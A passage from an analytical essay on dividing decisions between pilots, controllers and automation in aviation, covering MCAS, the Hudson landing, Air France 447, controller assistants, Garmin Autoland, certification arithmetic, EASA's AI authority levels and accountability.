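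The cutout switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim, leaving only the hand-turned trim wheels. A crew that used the switches immediately would have kept any trim error MCAS had already introduced and lost the quickest way to remove it. They needed to correct the trim electrically before using the switches. Separate switches for automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim would make the order less important, but would give the crew one more thing to identify in an emergency.

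Many autopilots simply disconnect when they can no longer cope. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, warn that this may bring the pilot back at the worst possible time. They propose showing the pilot how much control remains. For one control surface, the remaining share is:

1 − |*u*| / *u*ₘₐₓ

Here *u* is the surface's present deflection and *u*ₘₐₓ is its limit. If the autopilot is holding the surface at 15 degrees out of a possible 20, a quarter of the range remains, and the pilot can take over before it runs out. Such a display might have helped the crew of the Boeing 747 near San Francisco, who did not know how much control their autopilot was using to compensate for a failed engine. In simulator trials, Eraslan and colleagues found that sharing control on the basis of this measure kept the aircraft closer to its intended path and left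 more control in reserve. Their subjects were one airline pilot and several university students, whom they had trained for the task, so the trials do not show how a surprised crew would use the display. The display also takes up some of the pilot's attention throughout every flight, although few pilots will ever meet such a failure.

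## Keeping human judgement where there is time to use it

Most decisions on a flight allow far more time than a terrain recovery or a resolution advisory does. A crew may have half an hour to choose another airport to land at when a passenger is sick, or 20 minutes to plan a route around a line of storms. Finding the common cause of several failures, or choosing where to land a damaged aircraft, may take longer still. With this much time, a machine's faster response matters little, and the choice between pilot and system depends mainly on which decides better.

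Deliberation still delays a landing. An airliner at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, so if the crew thinks for five minutes after passing over a suitable airport, the airport is 40 miles behind, and flying back takes another five minutes plus the turn. With a fire on board, that delay can make an unhurried decision time-critical. A designer can reduce the delay by having the machine keep a current list of the airports within reach while the crew decides.

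### What a person may add

A machine can choose only among the possibilities its designers represented in it, but a person may notice that none of them fits. In November 2010, an engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 burst after takeoff from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. According to the ATSB, the crew held near the airport and spent about 50 minutes on the procedures that the aircraft displayed. When they entered the damage into the program that calculates landing distance, it gave no result. The crew had to recognise that this did not mean a landing was impossible. They removed the entries for a wet runway, because the runway was dry, and the program then calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare.

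People also have information that no sensor supplies. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from controllers' work. A controller may delay an instruction to keep several landing orders possible, or because they are still negotiating a transfer with the neighbouring sector. Software that registered only that the task was overdue would issue the instruction too early.

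Many unhurried decisions also involve conflicting goals. The nearest airport may have a short runway, while one 20 minutes further on has a long runway and a hospital nearby. A designer can weight runway length and flying time in advance, but the right weights depend on how ill the passenger is. Finally, people can improvise useful steps that no procedure calls for. Each of these abilities can fail, as when a crew trusts a mistaken hunch or improvises badly, so the case for human judgement needs evidence from real flights.

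### Counting the malfunctions that crews handle

Investigators look much more closely at the rare flights on which crews fail than at the many on which they cope. A working group on cockpit automation that advised the FAA tried to correct this imbalance. In its 2013 report, the group used records from observers who sat in the cockpit on ordinary airline flights to estimate that crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of flights.

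Jon Holbrook and other NASA researchers used that figure in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). Airlines made about 244 million jet flights between 2007 and 2016, so if 20 per cent had a malfunction, that is about 49 million flights. There were 388 accidents in the same period. Human error is commonly said to play a part in 80 per cent of accidents, which would be about 310 of these. On those figures, crews handled about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident that involved human error.

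Many of the malfunctions counted in this ratio are minor, and the flight would have ended safely whatever the crew did. Pilots therefore prevented fewer than 157,000 accidents for each one they helped to cause. How many fewer depends on the share of malfunctions that would have led to an accident if the crew had done nothing, which nobody has measured.

| Share of malfunctions that would become accidents without the crew | Accidents prevented in ten years |
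|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4,900 |
| 1 in 157,000 | about 310 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 49 |

The ratio is most useful as a break-even point. If more than one malfunction in 157,000 would have destroyed or damaged the aircraft without a crew, crews prevented more accidents in this way than their errors contributed to. That seems likely, because present aircraft rely on pilots to respond to many failures. But an aircraft designed to fly without pilots would handle some of those failures itself, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a well-designed replacement would perform. The comparison also leaves out hazards other than malfunctions, such as storms and controllers' mistakes.

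The working group was also concerned that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and hesitate to intervene, and that they still make mistakes about which automatic mode is active. Prinzel, Ellis and colleagues repeat these two concerns in *Examining the Changing Roles and Responsibilities of Humans*.

### US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 leaving New York's LaGuardia airport struck a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet and lost almost all thrust in both engines. About a minute later, the captain told the controller that the aircraft might end up in the Hudson River. It landed there about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and all 155 people on board survived.

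The NTSB found that the manufacturer had written the checklist for a double engine failure at cruising altitude, so it did not fit this emergency, and the crew had time for only about a third of it. The captain improvised, starting the auxiliary power unit (a small turbine that generates electricity) well before the checklist called for it. This kept all of the aircraft's automatic flight-control protections working, including the one against stalling, and they helped him fly slowly and safely down to the water.

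The investigators also had pilots try to reach a runway in a simulator, turning toward it immediately after the engines failed.

| Runway | Successful landings |
|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 2 of 6 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 5 of 7 |
| Teterboro, runway 24 | 1 of 2 |

Eight of the 15 attempts succeeded, but these pilots knew what was about to happen. In one further run, the investigators added 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, and the pilot failed to reach LaGuardia. One run is weak evidence, but the result is physically plausible. At 200 knots an aircraft flies nearly two nautical miles in 35 seconds, and if it is gliding away from the runway, it must fly back over that distance with less height. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river had offered the best chance of survival.

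The trials support the captain's decision, but they also suggest that a computer might have helped by working out the reachable runways within a second or two and offering LaGuardia while it was still in range. It would also have had to predict that the engines would not recover, which the crew needed time to establish. Nearly half of the immediate attempts to reach a runway in the trials still failed, and a real failure would have brought the aircraft down in a densely populated city. A system that ranked options only by the chance of reaching a runway would not have chosen the river, where the captain accepted the near-certain loss of the aircraft to avoid crashing in the city.

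### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet entered a region of ice crystals, which blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and stalled. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

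This crew had more time than the crew over New York, and an aircraft with two working engines. Holding a normal pitch and thrust would have kept it flying. The French investigators at the BEA found that the recorded speeds were wrong for less than a minute, so the original fault was gone for most of the emergency.

The crew of Flight 447 lost some of the automation's help at the moment they took over. Diedrich's *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung*, a German comparison of ways to return control to people, describes how Airbus flight controls step down through several modes as equipment fails. Faults in two air data units remove some protections and can remove the one that limits the angle of attack. Flight 447 lost that protection, so the pilot could stall the aircraft by pulling back on the stick.

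The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to cause it. The captain, who had been resting, came back to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not work out what was happening in the time that remained. The BEA also found that the two copilots had never practised either manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude.

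The A320's crew could tell at once that they had lost engine thrust, but the A330's crew faced contradictory indications and never agreed on what the aircraft was doing. A designer who relies on human judgement therefore has to consider how long a crew needs to diagnose the problem correctly from the displays. If the diagnosis is wrong, extra time may only let the crew persist with it. The automation could hold the last safe pitch and thrust for a minute while the crew compares the instruments. That would suit a loss of airspeed data in steady cruise, but not one that began during an abrupt manoeuvre.

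People remember the Hudson landing and flight 447 because one went unusually well and the other unusually badly, so a designer who relied on either would misjudge how crews usually perform. On other flights the BEA examined where similar probes had iced over, the crews kept control.

### What happens if nobody answers

Designers have four main ways to combine a machine's suggestion with human judgement. They differ most in what happens when the human does not respond.

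| Arrangement | If the human does not respond | A suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The human's existing plan continues | Choosing a diversion airport |
| Approval | The machine's plan waits | Sending a new route around weather |
| Veto with a deadline | The machine acts | A routine task that is easy to undo |
| Delegation agreed in advance | The machine acts once a defined event occurs | Incapacity of the pilot, or a lost link to an uncrewed aircraft |

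A recommendation leaves the most room for judgement, provided the human examines it. Diedrich cites research in which controllers responded faster to an artificial assistant's proposal when it resembled their own way of solving conflicts. Such proposals could save time, but a familiar proposal may be wrong, and quick agreement may mean that the controller has checked less. Showing two or three options with their drawbacks, such as a shorter runway or less remaining fuel, lets the person compare them.

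Requiring the pilot's approval prevents the machine from acting on a plan that nobody has looked at. But a plan can go out of date while it waits for approval. A route that cleared a storm ten minutes ago may now run through it, so the machine should recalculate the plan or withdraw it after a set time.

A veto with a deadline suits actions when delay would do more harm than an occasional mistake. Delegation in advance is a form of the prior consent Inagaki proposes, so it suits only dangers that a designer can define narrowly.

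### Adaptive delegation to a digital assistant

Veyrié and colleagues combined three of these arrangements in CODA, a digital assistant for air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports. In its manual mode, CODA only monitors and informs. In "Proactive-Light", it offers to take over a task and waits for approval. In "Proactive-Strong", it takes the task, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto.

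The controller keeps all work that affects the separation of aircraft, including detecting and resolving conflicts, and also handles emergencies. CODA may help with routine matters such as changing a transponder code or preparing a handover to the next sector. Whether it may take on a task depends partly on the task's purpose. For example, it might be allowed to handle a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but not one that keeps two aircraft apart. The task must also have limited consequences, stay visible to the controller and be reversible.

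CODA changes mode according to traffic, the number of tasks, and an estimate of the controller's mental strain from physiological and behavioural signals. It grades each as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and for the near future, and calculates a score:

score = *w* × current level + (1 − *w*) × predicted level

Here *w* is the weight that designers give to the present, between 0 and 1. Suppose *w* is 0.5, traffic is medium now and the system predicts high traffic. The traffic score is then 2.5. CODA compares the highest of the three scores with a threshold for each mode. If 2.5 were the highest score and the thresholds were 2 for Proactive-Light and 2.7 for Proactive-Strong, CODA would offer help but not take over a task. Each mode has a lower threshold for leaving than for entering, and the score must stay beyond a threshold for a minimum time, so CODA does not switch back and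 forth. CODA cannot enter Proactive-Strong without a reliable estimate of mental strain.

Veyrié and colleagues intend strain to raise the mode only when traffic or tasks are also demanding. But because CODA uses the highest score, a high strain reading could raise the mode by itself in light traffic. A designer would have to add a separate condition to prevent this.

Eight experienced controllers and several students took part in three design workshops between 2023 and 2024. The two controllers at the last workshop said five seconds was much too short for the veto. They preferred 10 seconds and thought 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until CODA had started it, and to see planned mode changes five or six minutes ahead, because these changes affect how they plan their traffic.

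A simple calculation supports their objection. Suppose a controller checks the assistant's display at regular intervals and needs three seconds to respond after noticing a new item. The table uses invented intervals to show the chance of responding before the deadline.

| Veto period | Checks every 12 s | Checks every 24 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 17% | 8% |
| 10 s | 58% | 29% |
| 15 s | 100% | 50% |

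Proactive-Strong is meant for busy periods, but a controller will probably check less often during them, so the veto is weakest then. A sound would help. The controllers' proposal would also help, because it ties the deadline to the start of the action instead of an arbitrary number of seconds. A longer veto period delays the relief a busy controller needs, and, as the veto calculation showed, it improves decisions only if the controller stops wrong actions far more often than right ones.

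The workshops collected opinions and did not measure performance. Two controllers are enough to reveal a problem with a five-second veto, but too few to establish that 15 seconds is right.

### Returning an aircraft to a controller

CODA leaves the human controller responsible for keeping aircraft separated. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing a digital controller that would guide aircraft itself and hand them back to a human controller when it reaches its limits. Diedrich's study, which DLR published in January 2026, estimates how early the digital controller would have to hand over two aircraft that were in conflict.

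| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Controller responds to the alarm | 3.1 s |
| Controller decides | 2.0 s |
| Controller speaks to the aircraft | 10.85 s |
| Pilot responds and the aircraft completes its manoeuvre | 151.3 s |
| **From alarm to completed manoeuvre** | **167.25 s** |
| Reserve for the existing conflict alert | 120 s |
| **Recommended lead time** | **287.25 s** |

The reserve keeps the current short-term conflict alert as an independent last defence. This alert warns controllers up to two minutes before a conflict. Diedrich took the times from earlier research, gives slightly different values for some steps elsewhere, and says the total still needs validation.

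The largest uncertainty is how long the controller needs to gather information. Diedrich lists this as a step before the decision, but the calculation includes no time for it between the controller's response and the two-second decision. Two seconds may be enough for a controller who has been watching the traffic, but one who has left these aircraft to a machine for an hour first has to find out where they are going and what else is nearby. If that took 30 seconds, the lead time would rise to about 317 seconds.

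Longer lead times make the digital controller's task harder. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 480 knots each are about 77 nautical miles apart 287 seconds before they meet. The controller would have to detect at that distance that it could not resolve the conflict. The earlier it has to do this, the more often it will hand back aircraft that would never have come close to each other.

Diedrich showed prototypes to seven air traffic researchers in a workshop and to one working controller online. For conflicts, the participants compared an immediate return after a brief warning, a countdown to the return, and a warning with a proposed solution. Four of the eight ranked the proposed solution first, and five ranked the immediate return last. Yet on a scale from −3 to 3, the immediate return scored 1.00 for practical qualities such as clarity and efficiency, while the proposed solution scored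 only 0.13. The proposed solution scored better for being new and interesting. Because there were only eight participants, nearly all of them researchers, these results don't establish which design would work best in a control room.

Their comments are more useful than the scores. Two people pointed out that a controller could mistake a countdown to the handover for the time left before the conflict. Diedrich's revised design therefore counts down to the closest approach. Six wanted the controller to confirm each handover, which would show that someone had noticed it. But one objected that the extra click was pointless because the controller could not refuse. In the revised design, the controller can take the aircraft, accept the machine's solution or finish another task first. If the conflict alert sounds, both aircraft return to the controller together without a click.

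Diedrich also describes an alternative, the ARGOS system from Eurocontrol's centre in Maastricht, which is meant to control simple traffic without supervision, for example at night. If something unexpected happens, such as an aircraft not carrying out an instruction within two minutes, ARGOS's solutions must keep the traffic safe for a certain period while the controller becomes involved again. Because every plan includes this handover time, the system doesn't have to predict its own failures as early. The approach probably also requires wider spacing between aircraft, which would limit it to quiet periods.

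### When the pilot cannot decide

If the only pilot of a small aircraft collapses in cruise, there may be an hour to choose an airport but nobody on board able to do so. The decision is still time-critical in the strict sense, because an unconscious pilot cannot make it however long is available. Emergency autoland was designed for this case. NewsNation's *Autonomous system successfully lands plane at Colorado airport* quotes the manufacturer, Garmin, as saying that the system can engage automatically when it determines that the pilot is unable to fly, or that a passenger can start it by pressing a button. It then selects an airport, flies there and lands. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* reports that it also talks to air traffic control and tells the passengers how to leave the aircraft.

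Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. The system activated by itself. Its designers had planned for an incapacitated pilot, but AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated. They had put on their oxygen masks and chose to leave the system engaged. FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* attributes that choice to the complex flying conditions, and AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the operator called it a "conservative judgment".

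According to *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, by the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT, the system chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, based on distance and runway length. It announced the landing by radio 19 minutes ahead, giving "pilot incapacitation" as the reason. The aircraft landed safely.

The system was therefore wrong about the pilots, but the error did little harm. They had many minutes to switch it off, and the operator said they were ready to take control if it malfunctioned. A false activation of MCAS or a false 5 g pull-up leaves a crew only seconds to respond. An automatic function can reasonably act on a weaker sign of trouble when it acts gently and a conscious pilot has ample time to cancel it.

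The false message to controllers was a more serious flaw. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes an FAA statement confirming that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The controllers therefore could not check the message. They would plan differently for an aircraft that nobody could fly than for one whose pilots might take over at any moment. A message that the system had detected no response from the pilot would have been accurate whether or not the pilots were able to fly.

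The landing shows that the system can work outside a test, but not how reliably, since a system that failed half the time would still have an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. The account of the pilots' choice also comes from their employer, and AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported soon afterwards that the NTSB was still deciding whether to investigate. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Garmin's system, but no second activation in a real emergency had been recorded. Regulators therefore have to rely on testing as they continue to approve emergency autoland for new types, including the Pilatus PC-12 Pro (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

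If a lone pilot is incapacitated and the aircraft has no autoland, a passenger has to land it, and few could. One passenger did land a King Air C90A safely in 2024 after the pilot suffered a fatal cardiac arrest, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2026). An imperfect autoland would still improve passengers' chances, so using it can be justified even if it flies no better than a healthy pilot.

### Airliners with one pilot at the controls

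Automatic landing adds to the appeal of flying airliners with fewer pilots. Under one proposal, extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would stay at the controls during cruise while the other slept. A study commissioned by EASA and carried out by a group led by NLR concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. It reached the same conclusion about flights with only one pilot on board.

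A lone pilot may become incapacitated or drowsy, has nobody to notice a mistake and must sometimes leave the seat. The resting pilot needs time to wake fully and understand the situation, and people think poorly for several minutes after deep sleep. The captain of flight 447 returned in about a minute and a half, which was too late even with two colleagues already at the controls. Emergency autoland could help if the pilot collapsed, but it doesn't check an alert pilot's decisions.

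EASA's conclusion is about what the evidence can demonstrate, not about what accident rate such flights would have. The agency limited the conclusion to current cockpits, which leaves room for new designs. Those designs would have to replace the second pilot's cross-checking as well as their manual work.

### The cost of keeping a human in reserve

Prinzel and colleagues note that handling an exception requires both enough time and a deep understanding of the system, and that skills can degrade without continual use. If automation handled 99 per cent of the conflicts for a controller who now resolves 20 a day, the controller would resolve only one every five days, and that one would probably be harder than average.

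For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with various amounts of automation to test which skills pilots lose. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls were mostly sound, even when they reported little recent practice. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

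In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow, which preserves handling skills and gives some practice in judging the aircraft's state. But a pilot can fly a perfect manual approach without diagnosing anything. Simulator exercises can provide practice in diagnosis if instructors vary the faults and don't announce them. A crew that knows an airspeed failure is coming practises the procedure but not recognising the failure, which is where the crew of flight 447 failed.

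Poor monitoring is a separate risk, because even a skilled person may fail to notice when to intervene. Prinzel and colleagues review research in which people came to rely on automation as the main detector of problems, paid less attention and grew tired of false alarms. Suggested remedies include showing people the same data the automation uses, making its status easy to see, keeping different automated systems consistent and preparing procedures for failures. These measures make monitoring easier, but a person still has to watch a system that almost never fails.

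Giving people real work is more promising. The controllers who advised on CODA recommended using it in moderation to preserve their skills, and said they would not adopt an assistant that needed constant checking. Because CODA leaves conflicts to the controller, its users would keep practising the skill they most need in an emergency. A digital controller that resolves conflicts itself removes that practice. Its designers could return some ordinary conflicts to the human controller during quiet periods. This would make traffic slightly less efficient, but the next handover would go to someone who had resolved conflicts recently.

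## Justifying the design and assigning responsibility

Before a function may act alone, its designer must show the regulator that it is safe enough, and someone must be responsible for what it does. Aviation law places much of that responsibility on the pilot in command, and largely assumes that the pilot directly controls the aircraft.

### The pilot in command and a function that acts first

In the United States, only the pilot in command may decide to depart from the rules when an in-flight emergency needs immediate action, and the pilot must answer for that decision. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards organisation ASTM, points out that the regulations give this power to the pilot personally and not to the airline.

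Suppose an automatic terrain recovery carries an airliner above the altitude its controller assigned. The pilot's emergency power to depart from a clearance would cover a pull-up by the pilot, but it is unclear whether it applies when the function pulls up before the pilot has made a decision. Blanks and colleagues suggest treating such predefined actions as procedures. The airline would write them into its operations specification, a regulator-approved document that sets out how it may fly, so that the pull-up would comply with an approved procedure.

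Like the prior consent Inagaki proposes, this suits a narrow response to a defined danger. It doesn't help when someone must decide which rule to break, and Blanks and colleagues leave open whether automation could ever have that power.

They also separate control authority from command authority. A captain keeps command while the first officer flies, so a machine that takes the controls for a few seconds does not necessarily take command. However, the captain can tell a first officer to stop, but cannot override some automated functions. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1*, a NASA paper (Lacher, Wing and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of full authority digital engine control, which most modern jet engines have. This system sets the fuel flow and power with no manual override, and if it fails, the engine fails.

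Engine control is a weak precedent for an automatic pull-up with no override. The engine computer controls the engine to deliver the thrust the pilot has asked for, and an airliner can fly on after losing one engine. The pull-up, however, replaces the flight path the pilot has chosen. The lack of an override is easier to defend when a function carries out the pilot's order than when it goes against one.

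### Classifying the harm

Two American airworthiness rules for large aircraft affect the evidence needed to justify a design. According to *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, section 25.1309 requires designers to limit how often equipment enters states that could lead to the loss of the aircraft, and to alert the crew to such failures. Section 25.1302 requires equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and to let the crew intervene in a manner appropriate to the task.

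The designer therefore lists the ways the function can fail in each phase of flight. It may fail to act, act needlessly, or start correctly and stop halfway. The designer classifies each failure by the harm it could do, and each class has a limit on how often the failure may occur. KNKT applied a limit of one in ten million flight hours to a "hazardous" failure on the Lion Air aircraft. The limit is stricter for a "catastrophic" failure, which could destroy the aircraft, and looser for a "major" one.

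The example below assumes limits of one major failure per 100,000 flight hours and one catastrophic failure per billion. A hypothetical terrain-avoidance function relies on one sensor and commands a needless pull-up once per million flight hours, with the error equally likely at any moment. For 2 per cent of each flight, the aircraft is so low and slow that a needless pull-up could make it stall and crash.

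| | Needless pull-up with height and speed to spare | Needless pull-up when low and slow |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Extra work for the crew | Possible stall into the ground |
| Class | Major | Catastrophic |
| Assumed limit, per flight hour | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Expected rate, per flight hour | About 1 in a million | 20 in a billion |
| Result | Ten times better than required | Twenty times too frequent |

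The designer could switch the function off when the aircraft is low and slow, but this would remove protection where the ground is closest. The designer could instead require a second sensor to agree. If the second sensor blocks 99 per cent of the needless pull-ups, the dangerous ones fall to 0.2 per billion hours, well within the limit. But if one fault in ten affects both sensors, the second sensor blocks only about 89 per cent, and the rate is 2.2 per billion hours, more than twice the limit. Approval would therefore depend more on evidence that the sensors do not fail together than on the quality of either one.

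### What tests can prove

A test with no failures shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about three divided by the number of hours or trials. Confirming the rate for the major failure in the example would therefore take 300,000 hours without a needless pull-up. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly that many in about five weeks. For the catastrophic failure, the same fleet would need three billion hours, or 1,000 years. No flight test could confirm the catastrophic figure, so the designer has to support it by analysing the parts and how they can fail together.

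Correct activations are easier to test. About 150 successful recoveries in a row support the claim that the function works at least 98 per cent of the time, if the trials resemble the emergencies in which it will be used. Repeating one dive 150 times would provide little evidence of how the function performs in a steep valley or with a heavily loaded aircraft.

Tests with pilots support much weaker numerical claims. If 20 surprised crews all correct a false activation in a simulator, the true share of crews who would fail could still be nearly 14 per cent. Showing that fewer than one crew in 1,000 would fail requires testing about 3,000 crews. Designers should therefore be very reluctant to multiply a failure rate by a small probability that the pilot will not cope. Simulator trials are better at exposing bad assumptions, and a trial that combined repeated MCAS activations with the false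 warnings might have exposed one.

Hazard analyses nevertheless depend on such assumptions. The industry standard that Neogi and colleagues describe requires analysts to state how they expect the crew to respond to each failure, and a separate human-factors team does the work to support those expectations. Manufacturers have their own methods for validating the expected responses, but in May 2025 the industry had no well-established document on how to do it. After the 737 MAX accidents, airworthiness authorities asked two committees of the engineering standards body SAE to address the problem, and a subcommittee has begun drafting reports.

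Ignoring the crew would also distort the analysis. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55 per cent of them, and in over 45 per cent of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. A function that prevents the pilot from intervening may rule out some of these recoveries, which no analyst could have predicted or assigned a probability.

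Monitoring in service can test the assumptions behind the catastrophic figure long before an accident. In the example, the airline should record every activation, cancellation and disagreement between the sensors, together with the hours flown. If the sensors fail together ten times as often as the analysis assumed, the safety case is wrong even if no aircraft has come close to the ground. The designer should decide in advance which findings would lead to a software change and which would require switching the function off.

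### Europe's levels of AI authority

The March 2024 version of EASA's *Concept Paper* classifies AI applications into levels by how much authority they have. A later summary, which EASA (2026) presented to a conference of aviation authorities in September, adds a level 0 below these.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Makes all decisions |
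| 1A | Augments the human's abilities | Makes all decisions and carries them out |
| 1B | Helps the human select a decision or action | Makes all decisions and carries them out |
| 2A, 2B | Selects and carries out actions, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) with the human | Oversees everything and can override at any time |
| 3A | Makes decisions and carries them out | Monitors remotely and acts as a safeguard |
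| 3B | Makes decisions and carries them out unsupervised | Takes no part |

Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reports that an earlier draft of the scheme defined level 3B as action that the human cannot override. Guillaume Soudain, an EASA software expert, said in the article that this level would require "extremely powerful safety and security analyses" and an ethical assessment.

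The boundary between levels 2 and 3 determines who is accountable. At level 2, EASA holds the human user accountable because that person can override the system. It accepts that accountability will need to be rethought for level 3. If the pilot had no time to use the override, the function would still be at level 2 on paper, and the pilot would remain accountable for an action that nobody could have stopped. One question EASA recommends to regulators is whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A designer should answer it with a measured time budget before choosing the level.

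None of this is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that this first stage prepares for AI that assists people or works in a team with them (levels 1 and 2). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA's September paper mentions the first proposal but not a second. Guidance on level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft on operations with the human remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August.

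Manufacturers can begin before the rules are final. EASA's *AI Roadmap 2.0* notes that certification projects already use the agency's first two concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design.

In the United States, the FAA approves an aircraft's systems against a set of regulations that it negotiates with the applicant. Neogi and colleagues observe that these rules implicitly treat the aircraft as the tool of a responsible pilot. A learned function has to fit them, and will probably find the requirement for predictable behaviour the hardest to meet. An operator also needs the FAA's permission to use the function in a particular way. Lacher and colleagues identify this operational approval as a central obstacle for automation that keeps aircraft apart without a pilot or controller as backup. They report that the FAA is considering a new licence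 for companies that supply such systems with traffic information.

### When a learned component makes the decision

Engineers can trace conventional flight software from each requirement to the code that meets it. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, so engineers can learn little from its code about how it will behave over unfamiliar terrain. EASA therefore proposes "learning assurance", which requires the developer to show that the data are correct and representative, that the trained model performs well on data not used in training, and that small disturbances in its inputs do not cause large changes in its output.

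All three depend on a precise statement of the conditions in which the component will operate, such as the range of speeds, weather and terrain. A model trained on 10,000 daylight approaches may still be untested at night. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, finds that developers have no detailed guidance on writing this statement, and offers a table format for it.

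A trusted monitor, the basis of run-time assurance, can reduce what the developer has to prove about the learned component. Suppose the component commands a dangerous manoeuvre once in 10,000 hours, and a simple monitor misses one in 100,000 of those commands. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets past the monitor once in a billion hours. The developer can support the component's figure with 30,000 hours of representative testing without a dangerous command. The monitor has to meet a far higher standard, but engineers can analyse its few fixed rules much more thoroughly than a neural network.

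The monitor can only enforce limits on quantities it can measure. It can compare a predicted path with a terrain database, but it cannot detect that a diversion airport is a poor choice for a particular patient. It must also use inputs separate from those of the function it checks, so that one faulty input does not cause errors in both. Each time it blocks a good command, the aircraft loses a manoeuvre it may have needed.

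European guidance so far gives developers limited credit for this arrangement. In 2024, EASA said it would initially accept components trained on labelled examples only below the two most demanding assurance levels, which cover the most safety-critical items. It also ruled out lowering the level of any item inside an AI component. On a strict reading, a developer could not use a monitor to justify a lower level for the learned part of a function whose failure would be catastrophic. The 2026 draft may loosen this slightly. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft would lower the required level by one step for AI that makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures. This is a blogger's summary, so a designer should check it against the draft itself.

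Some pilots object to learned decision-makers even with such limits. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as saying that "black box" systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision. A monitor does not resolve this objection, because it restricts what the component can do without showing how the component reaches its decisions.

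### Who acts and who answers

People can delegate authority and responsibility to a machine, but not accountability. Lacher and colleagues apply this to a future aircraft that keeps itself clear of other traffic. The automation would choose and fly any avoidance manoeuvre, and the operator (the company or person in control of the flight) would answer to the regulator for the result. A company supplying traffic data might answer to both the operator and the regulator.

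Aircraft maintenance already works this way. The pilot is accountable for checking that a licensed mechanic has signed the logbook, but does not inspect the repair. The mechanic is accountable for the work, and the airline for hiring and training qualified staff. Lacher and colleagues argue that when several parties seem to share accountability for one function, the function has not been divided finely enough, which can cause confusion or scapegoating. For an automatic pull-up, "safe operation" is too broad to assign. The accuracy of the terrain data, the repair of the sensors, the crew's training and the decision to switch the function off each need a named party.

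The manufacturer's share of responsibility is growing. Traditionally, the manufacturer built the aircraft and the airline decided how to use it through procedures and training. Blanks and colleagues argue that with more autonomous aircraft, the manufacturer's software will in effect make operational decisions that used to belong to the airline's pilots and dispatchers. An airline could once change its response to a warning by issuing a new procedure. If the response is in the software, the airline must wait for the manufacturer to change and distribute the software.

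Blanks and colleagues still think it logical for the operator to remain accountable, because it buys, configures and maintains the automation. They add the conditions that the operator must be able to see how the automation makes decisions and adjust the automation to fit its own procedures, and that the manufacturer must state the limits of what the automation can do. If these conditions are not met, the argument for holding the operator accountable fails. The airlines that flew the first 737 MAX aircraft, for example, did not know how MCAS made decisions or what its limits were.

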